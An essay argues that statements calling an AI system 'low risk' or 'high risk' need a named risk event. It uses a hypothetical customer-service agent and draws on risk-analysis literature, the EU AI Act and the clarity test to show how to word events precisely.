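# Specifying the risk event when stating the risk level of an AI system

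## Risk events, risk levels and the reports that state them

People who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems often sum up their findings in a phrase such as "low risk" or "high risk". Such a phrase is a *risk ascription*, a statement that assigns a *risk level*, in words or numbers, to an event, an activity or a whole system. The *risk event* is the possible, unwanted event that the statement concerns. Writers of reports on AI often give the level without the event, which raises the question of how much a reader can learn from the level alone.

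A hypothetical company runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent handles 2 million customer conversations a year. It can look up orders and addresses, issue refunds, and advise customers on using the products they bought. In its report, the company describes the agent only as "low risk".

A customer who reads this may wonder whether the agent could show her home address to a stranger. The company's accountants are more likely to think of refunds that go to people who aren't entitled to them. A parent may wonder what happens if the agent wrongly answers a question about whether a drain cleaner is safe to use around a toddler. A leak of personal data, a wrong refund and harmful advice have different causes, and the risk of one can change while the others stay the same, so the company could be right about refunds and badly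 wrong about leaks. For example, a cap on refunds limits the loss from wrong refunds but does nothing to protect addresses.

### Four things people call "risk"

Some of the trouble lies in the word itself. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates four uses of it. Applied to the customer agent, they come out like this:

- An unwanted event: "Leaks of personal data are a risk with this agent."
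- The cause of an unwanted event: "The agent's access to the address database is a risk."
- The probability of an unwanted event: "The risk of a wrong refund is 0.2% per conversation."
- The expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity: "The risk from wrong refunds is 8 cents per conversation" (if the average wrong refund costs $40).

When several harmful events are possible, the expected harm is the sum of these products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists the same four senses and adds a fifth from decision theory, in which people choose "under risk" when they know the relevant probabilities. Expected harm is a fairly new meaning of "risk." It entered risk analysis through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, and is now the standard technical sense in many disciplines.

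An event such as a leak, or a cause such as a database, is not a quantity, so it can't be high or low. A company that writes "low risk" therefore presumably means probability, expected harm or some looser mixture of the two, and the reader has to guess which.

A calculation of expected harm can mistakenly combine the probability of one event with the cost of another. To illustrate expected harm, Kasirzadeh multiplies a 1% chance that a language model gives incorrect medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000, and gets $5,000 per consultation. The example is only meant to show the form of the calculation, but it treats every instance of wrong advice as if it led to a liability claim, and most presumably never do. If one wrong answer in a hundred led to a claim, the expected cost would be $50 per consultation.

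### The committee that tried to define the word

Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk" soon after the society was founded in 1980. The committee worked for four years, then gave up and advised each author to define the word in their own way and explain the definition clearly.

The society's historians, Deisler and Schwing (2020), describe in *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000* a brief early effort that members soon abandoned, and then a new Definitions Committee in 1985 under the consultant Lawrence Gratt. The committee grew from eight experts to fourteen and at one point had as many as 13 candidate definitions of "risk". By March 1987 its members had failed to agree on "risk", "hazard" or "risk assessment" and no longer expected to. The historians could trace no activity after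 a meeting in 1988, and they mention a draft report but no final one, so Kaplan's version is probably a little tidier than the events. Gratt (1989), the chairman, supports the core of Kaplan's version in *The Definition of Risk and Associated Terminology for Risk Analysis*. He writes that the committee had expected easy agreement on the common terms, but after about two years it gave up on official definitions and turned to setting out the different ones in use.

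Thirty years later, the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) still called agreement on a single set of definitions unrealistic and listed seven definitions of "risk" side by side. Kasirzadeh cites one of the seven as the society's definition. The glossary also separated definitions of risk from ways of measuring it, such as a probability or an expected loss, and warned that none of these measures is risk itself.

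The committee's advice is sensible, and anyone writing a report on an AI system could follow it in a sentence. But a company that states "by risk we mean probability" still has to say which event the probability refers to.

### Hazard, severity and likelihood

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a source of possible harm, and *severity* is the size of the harm if it occurs. *Likelihood*, in the glossary by Aven and colleagues, means the same as probability. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explain the difference between hazard and risk with a sea crossing. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but a passenger on a large liner runs a much smaller risk than someone in a rowboat because the liner has more safeguards. Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness of the danger as a safeguard. Adding safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes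 but never bring it to zero.

The customer agent's access to address records is a hazard in this sense, and it exists even when no incident occurs. An identity check before the agent reads out an address is a safeguard.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies this vocabulary to AI and defines hazards as conditions that can lead a system to produce harm. One example is a language model whose output contains bias that harms some groups and benefits others. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard as "critical", because the output could contribute to injuries to several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. This hazard is something a model does, whereas the ocean in Kaplan and Garrick's example is a hazard simply by being there. The line between hazard and event is therefore not drawn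 consistently, which is acceptable as long as a report also states the event, under whatever label.

### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

According to Kaplan and Garrick, anyone who analyses a risk has three questions to answer:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

A full answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage. The risk of an activity is the set of triplets *R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, with one for each scenario *i* from 1 to *N*. Each scenario is a category of events. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The analyst should define the categories so that no event falls into two of them.

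Kaplan later suggested starting by writing down the "as planned" scenario. For the customer agent, that might be that it answers correctly, refunds only what the company owes, and shows customers only their own data. The unwanted events are departures from this scenario. Part of the list could look as follows, with invented figures.

| What can happen | How likely, per conversation | Consequences |
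|---|---|---|
| The agent grants a refund that the company does not owe | 1 in 500 | A loss of $40 on average |
| The agent shows one customer's personal data to another | 1 in 1,000,000 | Costs of $80,000 on average |
| The agent gives advice that leads to an injury | 1 in 200,000 | An injury to one customer |

Over 2 million conversations, the company should expect about 4,000 wrong refunds and two leaks. Each has an expected loss of $160,000 a year. The two risks are equal if "risk" means expected harm, but the risk of a wrong refund is 2,000 times higher if it means probability. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence and to keep every row of the list. They also allow the list to include different kinds of damage, so the company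 can report the injury in the last row without putting a price on it.

No list of this kind is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study complained that they worried less about the scenarios in it than about those its analysts had missed. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row for "everything else" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the row has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would have its own row.

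The middle column can contain either a frequency or a probability. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which an observer can in principle count, and "probability" for a degree of confidence based on what someone knows. The company can count its leaks after a year of service, but before launch it can only state its confidence that the count will stay below some number. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk depends on the observer, and mention a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox contained a rattlesnake that other people had put there. He would have said that reaching in was no risk at all, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

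### Possible worlds and three accounts of risk

Some philosophers think the mailbox was risky because of the snake, not because of what anyone knew about it. They explain this using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have been. The actual world is one of these, and another is exactly like it except that you caught an earlier bus this morning. The less the actual world would have to change to become another world, the more similar, or "closer", that world is. For example, a customer might mistype one digit of an order number, and the agent might open a stranger's record but stop because the names do not match. A world in which the two customers share a name, and the agent reads out the wrong address, is very close. A world in which the agent posts the entire customer database on a public website is much further away if several separate controls would first have to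 fail. The *modal closeness* of an event is the closeness of the closest world in which it occurs. An event that could easily happen may still be unlikely. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of the climber Honnold, who could easily fall to his death although his skill makes a fall improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that nobody has made clear how to define or determine the distance between worlds.

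*Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace, 2024) compares the three accounts of risk that dominate the recent philosophical literature. On the orthodox *probabilistic account*, the risk of an event is higher the more probable the event is, given the evidence. On the *modal account*, which Duncan Pritchard proposed in 2015, the risk is higher the less the actual world would have to change for the event to occur. On the *normic account*, which Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach put forward in 2020, the risk is higher the less the event would need special explanation if it occurred, given the evidence. The accounts give conflicting risk levels for some events, and each has counterexamples.

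### Evaluation reports and incident reports

Risk levels for AI systems appear mostly in two kinds of document. The first, an *evaluation report*, describes what a system did in tests or might do in use. The developer usually writes it, sometimes with outside testers or auditors, who may also publish their own reports. Managers use it to decide whether to release the system, business customers to decide whether to buy it, and regulators to decide whether to step in.

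Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that the risk estimates developers publish are largely limited to measurements of what a model can do. They cite documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They regard a capability as a source of risk, or a hazard in the vocabulary above, so a capability score can inform a risk estimate but cannot replace it. They outline a different division of labour, in which developers build scenarios that run from hazard to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. A regulator could do little with "low risk" under this scheme, because the comparison requires a stated harm and a likelihood.

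Adjectives can still be useful. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes them as the normal product of a qualitative assessment, which can conclude that a risk is "small" or "bigger than" another, whereas a quantitative analyst computes probabilities and consequences. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an example, falls between the two. Its compilers sort threats into broad categories of likelihood and impact and plot them on a grid. Despite the broad categories, readers know what each rating refers to because each entry is a particular threat, such as a pandemic or a cyber attack.

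An *incident report* describes what happened, for example that the customer agent gave one customer's address to another on a certain day. The company that runs the system usually writes the report, because it holds the logs, but an affected customer, a journalist or an outside researcher may report the event first. Engineers read it to find the fault, and managers read it to decide whether to switch the agent off. The people whose data leaked need it to protect themselves. Public authorities may need it to enforce the law, though laws define "incident" differently. The event has already occurred, but the author must still choose whether to describe it as a failed identity check, a disclosure of personal data, or the fraud that a stranger later committed with the address.

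That choice also affects the next evaluation. Touzet and colleagues want developers to revise their risk estimates as incidents come in, which works only if the evaluators and the incident team count the same event. If the evaluators measured how often the agent skips an identity check, and the incident team records only customer complaints, the company cannot use the complaints to check the figure in its evaluation report.

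## Whether a risk level means anything without a named event

The company that calls its customer agent "low risk" has stated a risk level without naming the event it refers to. A critic might make any of three claims, and each needs its own argument.

- The *structural claim* is that a risk level is always the level of some event. An agent, a bridge or a drug has a risk level only through the events that it might bring about.
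- The *semantic claim* is that a sentence which gives a risk level without naming an event has no complete meaning, unless the context supplies the event.
- The *practical claim* is that people who write reports on AI systems must therefore name the event.

People can accept some of these claims and reject others, despite the "therefore". A philosopher might think that risk belongs to events but that readers usually know well enough which events an author means. A regulator with no opinion on the meaning of "risk" might still insist on named events because vague reports are hard to check.

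### Pritchard's target risk event

Duncan Pritchard, who proposed the modal account, ties an activity's risk level to a specific event. Pritchard (2018), in *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice*, writes that people who evaluate the risk of an activity have in mind a possible but unwanted outcome, which for a flight might be death in a crash. He calls this outcome the *risk event*, or the *target risk event* of the assessment, and proposes to judge how risky the activity is by how modally close that event is.

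Pritchard's account supports the structural claim directly but the semantic claim only a little, because it describes what evaluators have in mind, which is different from what their sentences mean. If a speaker and a listener have the same event in mind, neither needs to mention it. Pritchard gives no advice on how to write reports, so the practical claim needs a further argument, which depends on who reads them.

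Pritchard's argument against the probabilistic account also requires a fixed event. Pritchard compares two bomb plots with equal odds and stresses that the explosion would be the same in both. If the outcomes differed, a reader could attribute any difference in risk to one outcome being worse.

The paper's main application is to criminal courts, a system that people might want to rate as a whole. Pritchard takes wrongful conviction as the risk event. The legal scholar Samuel Gross and colleagues had estimated that thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of about 15 million American convictions over fifteen years were miscarriages of justice. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that few human institutions make so few mistakes. Pritchard objects that a wrongful conviction could be rare and still happen very easily. They disagree about the level of risk, but they are all discussing the same event.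 If the event were a wrongful acquittal, the same courts might deserve a very different rating. A court that acquitted every defendant would have no risk of convicting an innocent person but would free every guilty one, so it would be misleading to call it "low-risk" without naming the event.

An essay on the modal account in The Philosophers' Magazine treats everyday activities the same way. Juggling dynamite is risky because it will probably kill the juggler. Juggling oranges is hardly risky at all, but the essay still names an event that the low risk level could refer to, which is getting an orange in the eye.

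### The rival accounts need an event too

Rejecting the modal account does not avoid the structural claim, because O'Sullivan and Mace formulate all three accounts as accounts of "risk-events", meaning events with disvalue. The accounts differ only over what makes such an event high or low risk. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, prefer to say that risk belongs to propositions, so the risk of a plane crash is the risk of the proposition that a plane crashes. In a recent talk with the same title, Ebert (2026) speaks of the risk of a "hypothetical scenario". These are differences of vocabulary, at least for the purpose of writing a report.

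The accounts agree because each uses a measure that applies only to something that may or may not be so. An assessor can assign a probability to "the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger", but not to "the agent". On the modal account, the assessor looks for the closest possible world in which the event occurs. A search for the closest world that contains the agent would end at once, since the agent exists in the actual world. On the normic account, the assessor asks how much special explanation an event would need, so there has to be an event to explain.

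The proposal by Ebert and colleagues usefully broadens the claim. A proposition can describe an event or a state of affairs, such as a defendant's innocence or bad snow on a mountain. An AI company might want to know the risk that its training data contain medical records, which can be true without anything happening. "Event" in the structural claim should therefore also cover states of affairs. A simple check is whether a full clause can follow "the risk that".

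O'Sullivan and Mace also have to choose an event before they can test any of the three accounts on their example of a woman deciding whether to run a marathon. She might pull a muscle, damage her kidneys, raise her cortisol levels or die of cardiac arrest, and they suppose that she is most concerned about cardiac arrest. They cite a medical review that put sudden cardiac deaths at between 0.6 and 1.9 per 100,000 marathon runners. Pulled muscles are presumably far more common, so a friend who told her only that marathons are "low risk" could be right about cardiac arrest but wrong about pulled muscles.

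### Calling a system "high-risk"

Ebert and colleagues analyse sentences such as "The risk of a plane crash is very low", but leave out judgements about activities and decisions, such as "Drilling into this wall is risky". They still regard these judgements as important for the connection between risk and decisions.

"This AI system is high-risk" belongs with the sentence about drilling, because its subject is a thing and it mentions nothing that might happen. Nobody can therefore cite the paper as proof of what the sentence means. A system is even further from an event than drilling is, because drilling is at least something people do, while a system that nobody has deployed may do nothing. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) themselves conclude in *AI and Human Oversight* that the risk arises when someone uses the system for a particular decision and is not an intrinsic attribute of the system.

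Some frameworks assign an overall risk rating to a system. An assessor first decides how much influence the system has over a decision, then how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and looks up the rating on a grid that combines the two.

| Consequences of a wrong decision | System has little influence | System has some influence | System has great influence |
|---|---|---|---|
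| Minor | Low | Low-Medium | Medium |
| Moderate | Low-Medium | Medium | Medium-High |
| Serious | Medium | Medium-High | High |

"Medium" appears in three cells, so it can describe a system that makes trivial decisions on its own or one that has a small influence on serious decisions. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell which.

In one example, Kandikatla and Radeljić rate a system that books hospital appointments "Low to Medium". They mention delays, missed appointments and mild dissatisfaction, and consider direct harm to patients' health unlikely. Missed appointments could well be frequent, while one that delays a cancer diagnosis would be rarer and much worse. The rating could be reasonable for the system as a whole and still mislead a patient about either event. They do list the harms next to the rating, so a reader of the full assessment can find much of what the rating leaves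 out.

### Applying the modal account to the customer agent

Pritchard's work on the courts suggests how to apply the modal account to an AI system, though doing so extends the theory. Here, the activity is handling 2 million conversations a year. An assessor picks an unwanted event and asks how much would have to change for it to occur. By this test, the leak of a single address is a much closer possibility than the publication of the whole database.

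If no event is named, the assessor can only assess the risk of "something unwanted". The agent already grants about 4,000 wrong refunds a year, so something unwanted happens in the actual world. No possible world is closer than the actual one, so the risk is as high as possible on the modal account. The company's claim of "low risk" would then be false, however well the agent protects addresses. The probabilistic account gives almost the same result, because the probability of at least one wrong refund in a year is practically 1.

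The example of AI can also count against the modal account. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, a manuscript from KTH, a Swedish university, argues that the modal account has to rate the risk of a technology transforming the world as low, because a transformed world is very different from the actual one. The author adds that people who worry about AI safety would hardly accept this reasoning about an existential catastrophe.

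The objection is serious if closeness depends on how different the world would be after the event. But Pritchard's wording can also mean that closeness depends on how much would have to change to bring the event about. A catastrophe that needed only a small fault to start it would then be close despite its enormous effects, as when a dropped match burns down a city. On either reading, the objection concerns the level of risk that the modal account assigns to a catastrophe. It doesn't affect the structural claim, and the manuscript itself opens by defining a risk as an unwanted possible event or outcome.

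### What speakers leave out

Linguists have studied what people leave unsaid when they talk about risk. In *frame semantics*, a theory developed by the linguist Charles Fillmore, a word calls to mind a typical situation, or *frame*, with several roles. *Frame Integration, Head Switching, and Translation* (Hasegawa, Ohara and colleagues, 2016) uses a frame for the English verb "risk" that goes back to work by Fillmore and Atkins in the early 1990s. In this frame, a *protagonist* performs an *action* that endangers an *asset* the protagonist values and may lead to a *harm*. Speakers rarely mention all four of these roles.

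| What the speaker emphasises | Example | What the hearer may have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The asset | "She risked her life by going to Iraq" | How she might have died |
| The harm | "He risked losing his life savings" | What he did with the money |
| The action | "He risked leaving the security of his home" | What could have happened to him |

Hasegawa and colleagues call sentences of the last kind "highly underspecified". The hearer learns that the speaker considers the action risky, but has to work out from the context what might go wrong. This is easy with "I wouldn't risk offending my colleagues", since anyone can imagine what offended colleagues might do. "I wouldn't risk waiting for her" takes more effort. They suggest that perhaps she is always late, and the people who wait for her will not find seats.

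"Our agent is low risk" resembles the sentence about waiting, although the study covers the verb "risk" and not adjectives such as "low-risk". The comparison also shows that the company's sentence leaves out who could be harmed. In the frame, the harm comes to the protagonist, who is also the person who chose to act. The company chose to deploy the agent, so "low risk" could naturally mean low risk to the company, but a customer who worries about her address will read it as low risk to her.

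Other work on frames supports the same conclusion. According to the entry on danger in a dictionary of frames from COERLL, a language centre at the University of Texas, there is always an asset and a danger, even if the speaker mentions neither. The entry distinguishes the danger from its cause. A life-saving operation raises the risk of infection, although nobody would call the operation itself a threat. Similarly, a helpful AI agent can raise the risk of harm without being a threat itself. In a handout for the Cambridge course *L113*, Teufel (2012) asks students to compare "There was a risk of fire" with "That man is a risk!" Without context, a listener can't tell from the second sentence whether the man might start a fire, sell secrets or make a minor mistake.

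### Whether the sentence is incomplete

None of this proves that such sentences are incomplete. "She has eaten" is complete although it names no food, because it means that she has eaten something. Someone could similarly defend the company by taking "high risk" to mean that the risk of some unwanted event is high, and "low risk" to mean that the risk of every unwanted event is low. The company's sentence would then be complete without naming an event or relying on context.

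This defence would make nearly every useful system "high risk", because nearly every one makes some trivial unwanted event likely. The customer agent, for example, will almost certainly annoy somebody with its greeting. No system in wide use would count as "low risk". People who use these words must therefore have a narrower range of events in mind. The semantic claim is right that the context has to contribute something, but it can supply a range of events instead of a single one.

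Failing to specify the range of events is a bigger problem for "low risk" than for "high risk". One bad event is enough to justify "high risk", but "low risk" covers every event in the range. Similarly, a doctor may call a patient unhealthy after finding one thing wrong, but has to rule out many things before calling the patient healthy. If the company never considered harmful advice, its "low risk" may be true of the events it had in mind and false of the events a parent assumes it covers.

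Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, examined how people use "risk", "risky", "safe" and related words. Numerical meanings are rare in everyday language, although most technical definitions of risk are quantitative. The adjectives often occur in comparisons, as in "safer" or "riskier", which Boholm and colleagues take as evidence against treating safety as all or nothing. But a comparison has to be made in some respect. If an update to the agent halves leaks and doubles wrong refunds, "the new version is safer" is true for leaks but false for refunds, and there may be no fact about which version is safer overall until someone decides how to weigh leaks against wrong refunds.

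In conversation, context usually makes clear which event the speaker means. "Drilling into this wall is risky" is a warning about asbestos if it comes from a building surveyor, and probably about a live cable if it comes from an electrician. Ebert and colleagues hold that every risk judgement depends on a body of evidence, and that when speakers do not mention which one, context supplies it, usually as the speaker's own evidence. They do not extend this to events, but the extension seems natural.

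A written report comes with much less context. It may reach people who have never met the author and can't ask what the author meant. The customer, the accountant and the parent each take "low risk" to refer to a different event, so their readings might conflict even if each is complete.

### A total with no single event

People who work with expected harm have the best reply to the structural claim. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write the quantity as

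*R* = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

where *P*(*E*) is the probability of an event *E*, *s*(*E*) is the severity of the harm, and the sum runs over all possible harmful events. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define the risk of an AI system in a similar way, as the expected size of the harm from its behaviour over a stated period. They use an integral when the possible outcomes form a continuous range. The result is one number for the whole system, and it is not the level of any particular event.

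Such a number can be meaningful and useful. In the invented figures for the customer agent, wrong refunds and leaks each cost $160,000 a year on average, so the expected loss from both is $320,000. An insurer that covers both can set a premium from the total, regardless of how it divides.

Ebert and colleagues provide some evidence that expected harm is a technical notion and not what people ordinarily mean by the risk of an event. A plane crash is so bad that its probability times its severity may well exceed the same product for an irritating neighbour on the flight. Yet telling a passenger that the risk of a crash is greater than the risk of an irritating neighbour would be misleading. Ebert and colleagues do accept that severity affects judgements about activities and decisions. The company's sentence, "Our agent is low risk", is closer to a judgement about an activity, so expected harm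 may fit it better than it fits "the risk of a crash".

The usual reply is that a total still needs a stated set of events. For example, the customer agent's harmful advice should also cause about ten injuries a year, at a rate of 1 in 200,000 conversations. If the company values an injury at $20,000, including these injuries raises the total from $320,000 to $520,000. At $1 million per injury, the total rises to $10.32 million. If a report gives a total without saying what it includes, readers can't tell which of these calculations it used. The company also has to avoid counting the same loss twice, as it would if the cost of a leak already included the resulting fraud and it listed fraud separately.

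No assessor can list every possible outcome and put a figure on it. A defender of expected harm could still leave the set of outcomes unstated by defining it as all of them, but that definition wouldn't describe what anyone has measured. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their monitoring method does not observe the total, the losses or the probabilities directly. It infers ratings for a system's data, hardware and model from how the system interacts with its surroundings, and uses them to estimate the risk. A reader who sees a low rating for the model would still want to know which harms the losses were meant to include.

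The structural claim should be revised, because a risk level can belong to a set of events as well as to a single one. When it belongs to a set, the report needs to state the set. Treating the total as the level of one very broad event, "some harm occurs", doesn't save the original claim, because the probability of that event is practically 1 for the customer agent whether the expected loss is $320,000 or $10.32 million.

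### The classes in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, is the most prominent case in which people call AI systems "high-risk" without naming an event. Gasiola and colleagues divide its system of classes into three levels:

- *Unacceptable risk:* the law prohibits certain practices, with some exceptions.
- *High risk:* the provider has to meet mandatory requirements, including a risk management system.
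- *Minimal risk:* the law imposes no mandatory requirements and encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

Some descriptions of the Act add a "limited risk" class, but Gasiola and colleagues follow legal scholars who do not treat it as a separate level.

A system can be classed as high-risk either because it is part of a product already covered by European safety law or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, as helping judges to interpret the law is. A lawyer can therefore establish that a system is high-risk by looking at its purpose, and "high-risk AI system" has a definite legal meaning although it names no event. This is a good counterexample to the semantic claim if that claim covers every use of "high risk".

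The natural reply is that a legal class sets legal obligations and does not measure a level of risk. Similarly, legislators set a minimum driving age partly because young drivers crash more often, but a driver's age does not measure how likely that driver is to crash. An exception in the Act supports this reply. The Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the exception to mean that the interference with people's rights is still excessive, but the purpose justifies moving the system from the prohibited class to the high-risk class. On that reading, the class can change while the interference stays the same, so it can't be a simple measure of that interference.

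The reply is right about the label but not about the whole law. The provider of a system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk class by showing that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission has to compare risks before it adds a use to the list, and providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks that remain. Each of these tasks requires judging how likely and how serious the harm is, and the legal class is not enough for that.

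Article 3(2) of the Act even favours the structural claim, because it defines risk by combining the probability that harm occurs with the severity "of that harm". Probability and severity must therefore refer to the same harm, which rules out the mismatch in Kasirzadeh's medical advice example. Many kinds of harm could count, because the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues also point out that the choice of event can change the probability a great deal, for instance if the event is harm at some point in a year rather than harm in one interaction.

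If the company means that its agent falls outside the Act's high-risk class, it should write that instead of "low risk", which is not the name of any of the three classes. Even if correct, that statement would give a customer no information about the chance of a leak.

### Risk as an effect on objectives

ISO 31000, the risk management guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), offers another way to avoid naming events by defining risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *An ontological and semantic foundation for safety and security science* (2019) defends this approach. It starts from objectives and uses them to connect risk and safety with performance, success and failure, so that the same concepts can serve a person, a company or a society.

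An organisation that knows its objectives may find it easier to state the risk to them than to compile a list of accidents. A company's customer agent, for example, could give answers that are a little too slow or unclear in a thousand conversations without causing anything that anyone would call an event. The company could still say that its objective of good service was at risk.

But this definition needs an objective to make a risk level informative, just as the others need an event. The risk to the objective "keep addresses private" is the risk that an address becomes known to someone who shouldn't have it. If service could fall short gradually, the company can decide what level it would regard as a failure and state the risk that service falls below that level.

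The definition is useful because it raises the question of whose objectives count. A company might have an objective for the cost of refunds but none for the safety of toddlers, and could then truthfully report that the risk to its objectives is low. The omission is easier to notice if the report names the events it covers, because a parent can see that "harmful advice" isn't among them.

The American National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk in a way that is closer to the structural claim. According to Banerjee and Raju, its framework for managing AI risk combines the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences.

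### When a report has to name the event

The practical claim needs the premise that people use reports to make decisions, because it doesn't follow from the structure of risk or the meaning of "risk" alone. O'Sullivan and Mace give a reason to accept this premise. They think we have a concept of risk so that we can make choices that reduce bad outcomes when we are uncertain. In one of their examples, a traveller can cross a river at a nearby ford that may be flooded or walk three times as far to another. If the near ford is flooded, she will have to turn back. Suppose that a local tells her only that the near ford is "risky". She might think she could drown and so choose the longer walk, although the worst that was likely to happen was a wasted hour.

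A rating may not need a named event if it triggers a fixed response. Kandikatla and Radeljić link each rating to a form of human oversight. For the loan system, which they rate "High", a bank officer makes the final decision. For the appointment system, staff watch the output and step in if something unusual happens. A manager could apply this scheme knowing only the rating, but the staff have to know what counts as unusual. If they are watching for double bookings, they may overlook a patient whose follow-up was never entered in the calendar.

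O'Sullivan and Mace consider a similar alternative to the concept of risk, in which people follow simple rules such as never using a certain ford in summer. They reply that such rules fail in new conditions. Someone who knew the rule was meant to avoid floods could adapt it to an unusually warm winter. Likewise, an engineer who knows that "high risk" referred to leaks can see that the rating needs another look when the company connects its agent to a new customer database, but would have no reason to make that connection from the rating alone.

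Gasiola and colleagues describe a further danger they call "risk hacking". Providers who measure their own risks have an incentive to choose whatever interpretation produces a low result. They might also collect less data, since a provider that estimates probability only from observed cases will report zero for any harm it has never recorded. If a report doesn't name the event, the provider can also choose it afterwards. After a leak, for example, it could say that "low risk" had referred to refunds.

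The practical claim therefore holds for most reports that reach outside readers, with some exceptions. A team that works only on leaks can write "risk is still low" in an internal memo without being misunderstood. A statement of a legal class can cite the relevant article of the law. A report of expected harm can list the set of events instead of just one.

A company that names an event can still choose a flattering one. "Low risk of disclosing a customer's address" might be true, but a hurried reader might think it means the whole agent is low-risk. A company that has tested only for leaks should add that it did not assess refunds or harmful advice. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the company found those risks to be low or never tested for them.

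## Describing the event so that anyone can tell whether it happened

Suppose the company replaces "low risk" with "low risk of privacy problems". This names an event, but so vaguely that two auditors could read all 2 million conversations and still disagree about how many privacy problems there were. One might count every time the agent discussed an order with the customer's husband, while the other might count only the times a stranger learned an address.

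### What the description has to contain

Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, and explains the definition term by term. "Harm", "caused" and "use" are also a good start on describing a risk event. The writer should add who suffers the harm and how bad it has to be, which makes five parts:

- *The harm.* "Privacy problem" could mean a leak, an intrusive question or a record that the company keeps for too long.
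- *Who or what suffers it.* A wrong refund costs the company money, while a wrongly refused refund costs the customer money.
- *The threshold of severity.* The company has to decide whether leaking a first name is enough. Laws set their own thresholds for incidents that companies must report, and a customer may care about much smaller ones.
- *The AI system's causal part.* The agent might send the data itself, or an employee might copy them from the agent's notes.
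- *The place or use.* A figure for written chats in one country may not hold for phone calls in another.

The causal part usually takes the most work. Habli distinguishes direct causes, such as software that steers a driverless car, from indirect ones, such as software that advises a doctor who then decides. The customer agent is a direct cause when it issues refunds, but its advice about drain cleaner can hurt a toddler only through something a parent does. Habli also follows the usual practice of treating unintended harm as a safety incident and malicious harm as a security event. A company that counted only safety incidents could leave out every address that a fraudster tricked its agent into revealing.

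Even with all the facts, it can be hard to tell whether the advice caused an injury, because the parent might have used the drain cleaner anyway. A company can judge each case separately, which works well for leaks because the log records who sent what. Or it can count every injury that follows a conversation about a product, whatever the cause, and compare the rate with that of similar customers who never asked the agent. The second method avoids arguments about blame but needs a good comparison group.

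### The clarity test

Decision analysts use the *clarity test* to check whether an event is described well enough. Ronald Howard, who helped to found the field, imagined a *clairvoyant* who knows every fact about the past, present and future but has no judgement. An event passes the test if the clairvoyant could say whether it occurred without asking what the writer meant. "A serious privacy breach" fails because the clairvoyant knows exactly who saw which address and when, but can't tell whether the company would call that serious.

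Howard explains in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test makes sure people know what they are talking about, whatever they go on to say about it. The test does not determine the level of risk. *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)* discusses why the clairvoyant cannot provide probabilities. Someone who already knows whether a leak will happen has no uncertainty to express. The company and its critics can therefore agree on the wording of an event while disagreeing about how likely it is.

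Forecasters face the same problem when they ask whether something will happen by a given date. Before anyone makes a forecast, the person who sets the question writes *resolution criteria*, which state what counts as a "yes", how to treat odd cases and usually which source will be used to decide the answer. Naming a source is useful because forecasters need a way to find out whether the event happened.

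The company's next attempt is "the agent discloses one customer's personal data to another customer". This is much better than "privacy problems", and a clairvoyant could tell whether it happened in nearly every conversation, but some cases are still unclear.

In one case, a man who has never bought anything from the company pretends to be his ex-wife, gives her order number and learns her new address. This may be the leak she fears most, but the event as worded has not occurred, because he isn't a customer. The company should replace "to another customer" with "to anyone other than that customer". It then has to make an exception for people she has named on her account, or telling her new partner where a parcel is going would count as a leak.

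In another, the agent gets one letter of an email address wrong and sends a delivery notice, with a customer's name and street, to a stranger. The stranger's spam filter deletes it unread. The clairvoyant knows all this but does not know whether "disclose" requires a reader. Either answer would do, but the company can see from its logs where a message went and usually can't see whether anyone read it, so it makes sense to count every message delivered. A wording that settles both cases is:

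> While handling a customer conversation, the agent sends a customer's home address, phone number or payment details to anyone other than that customer or a person named on the customer's account, whether or not the recipient reads them.

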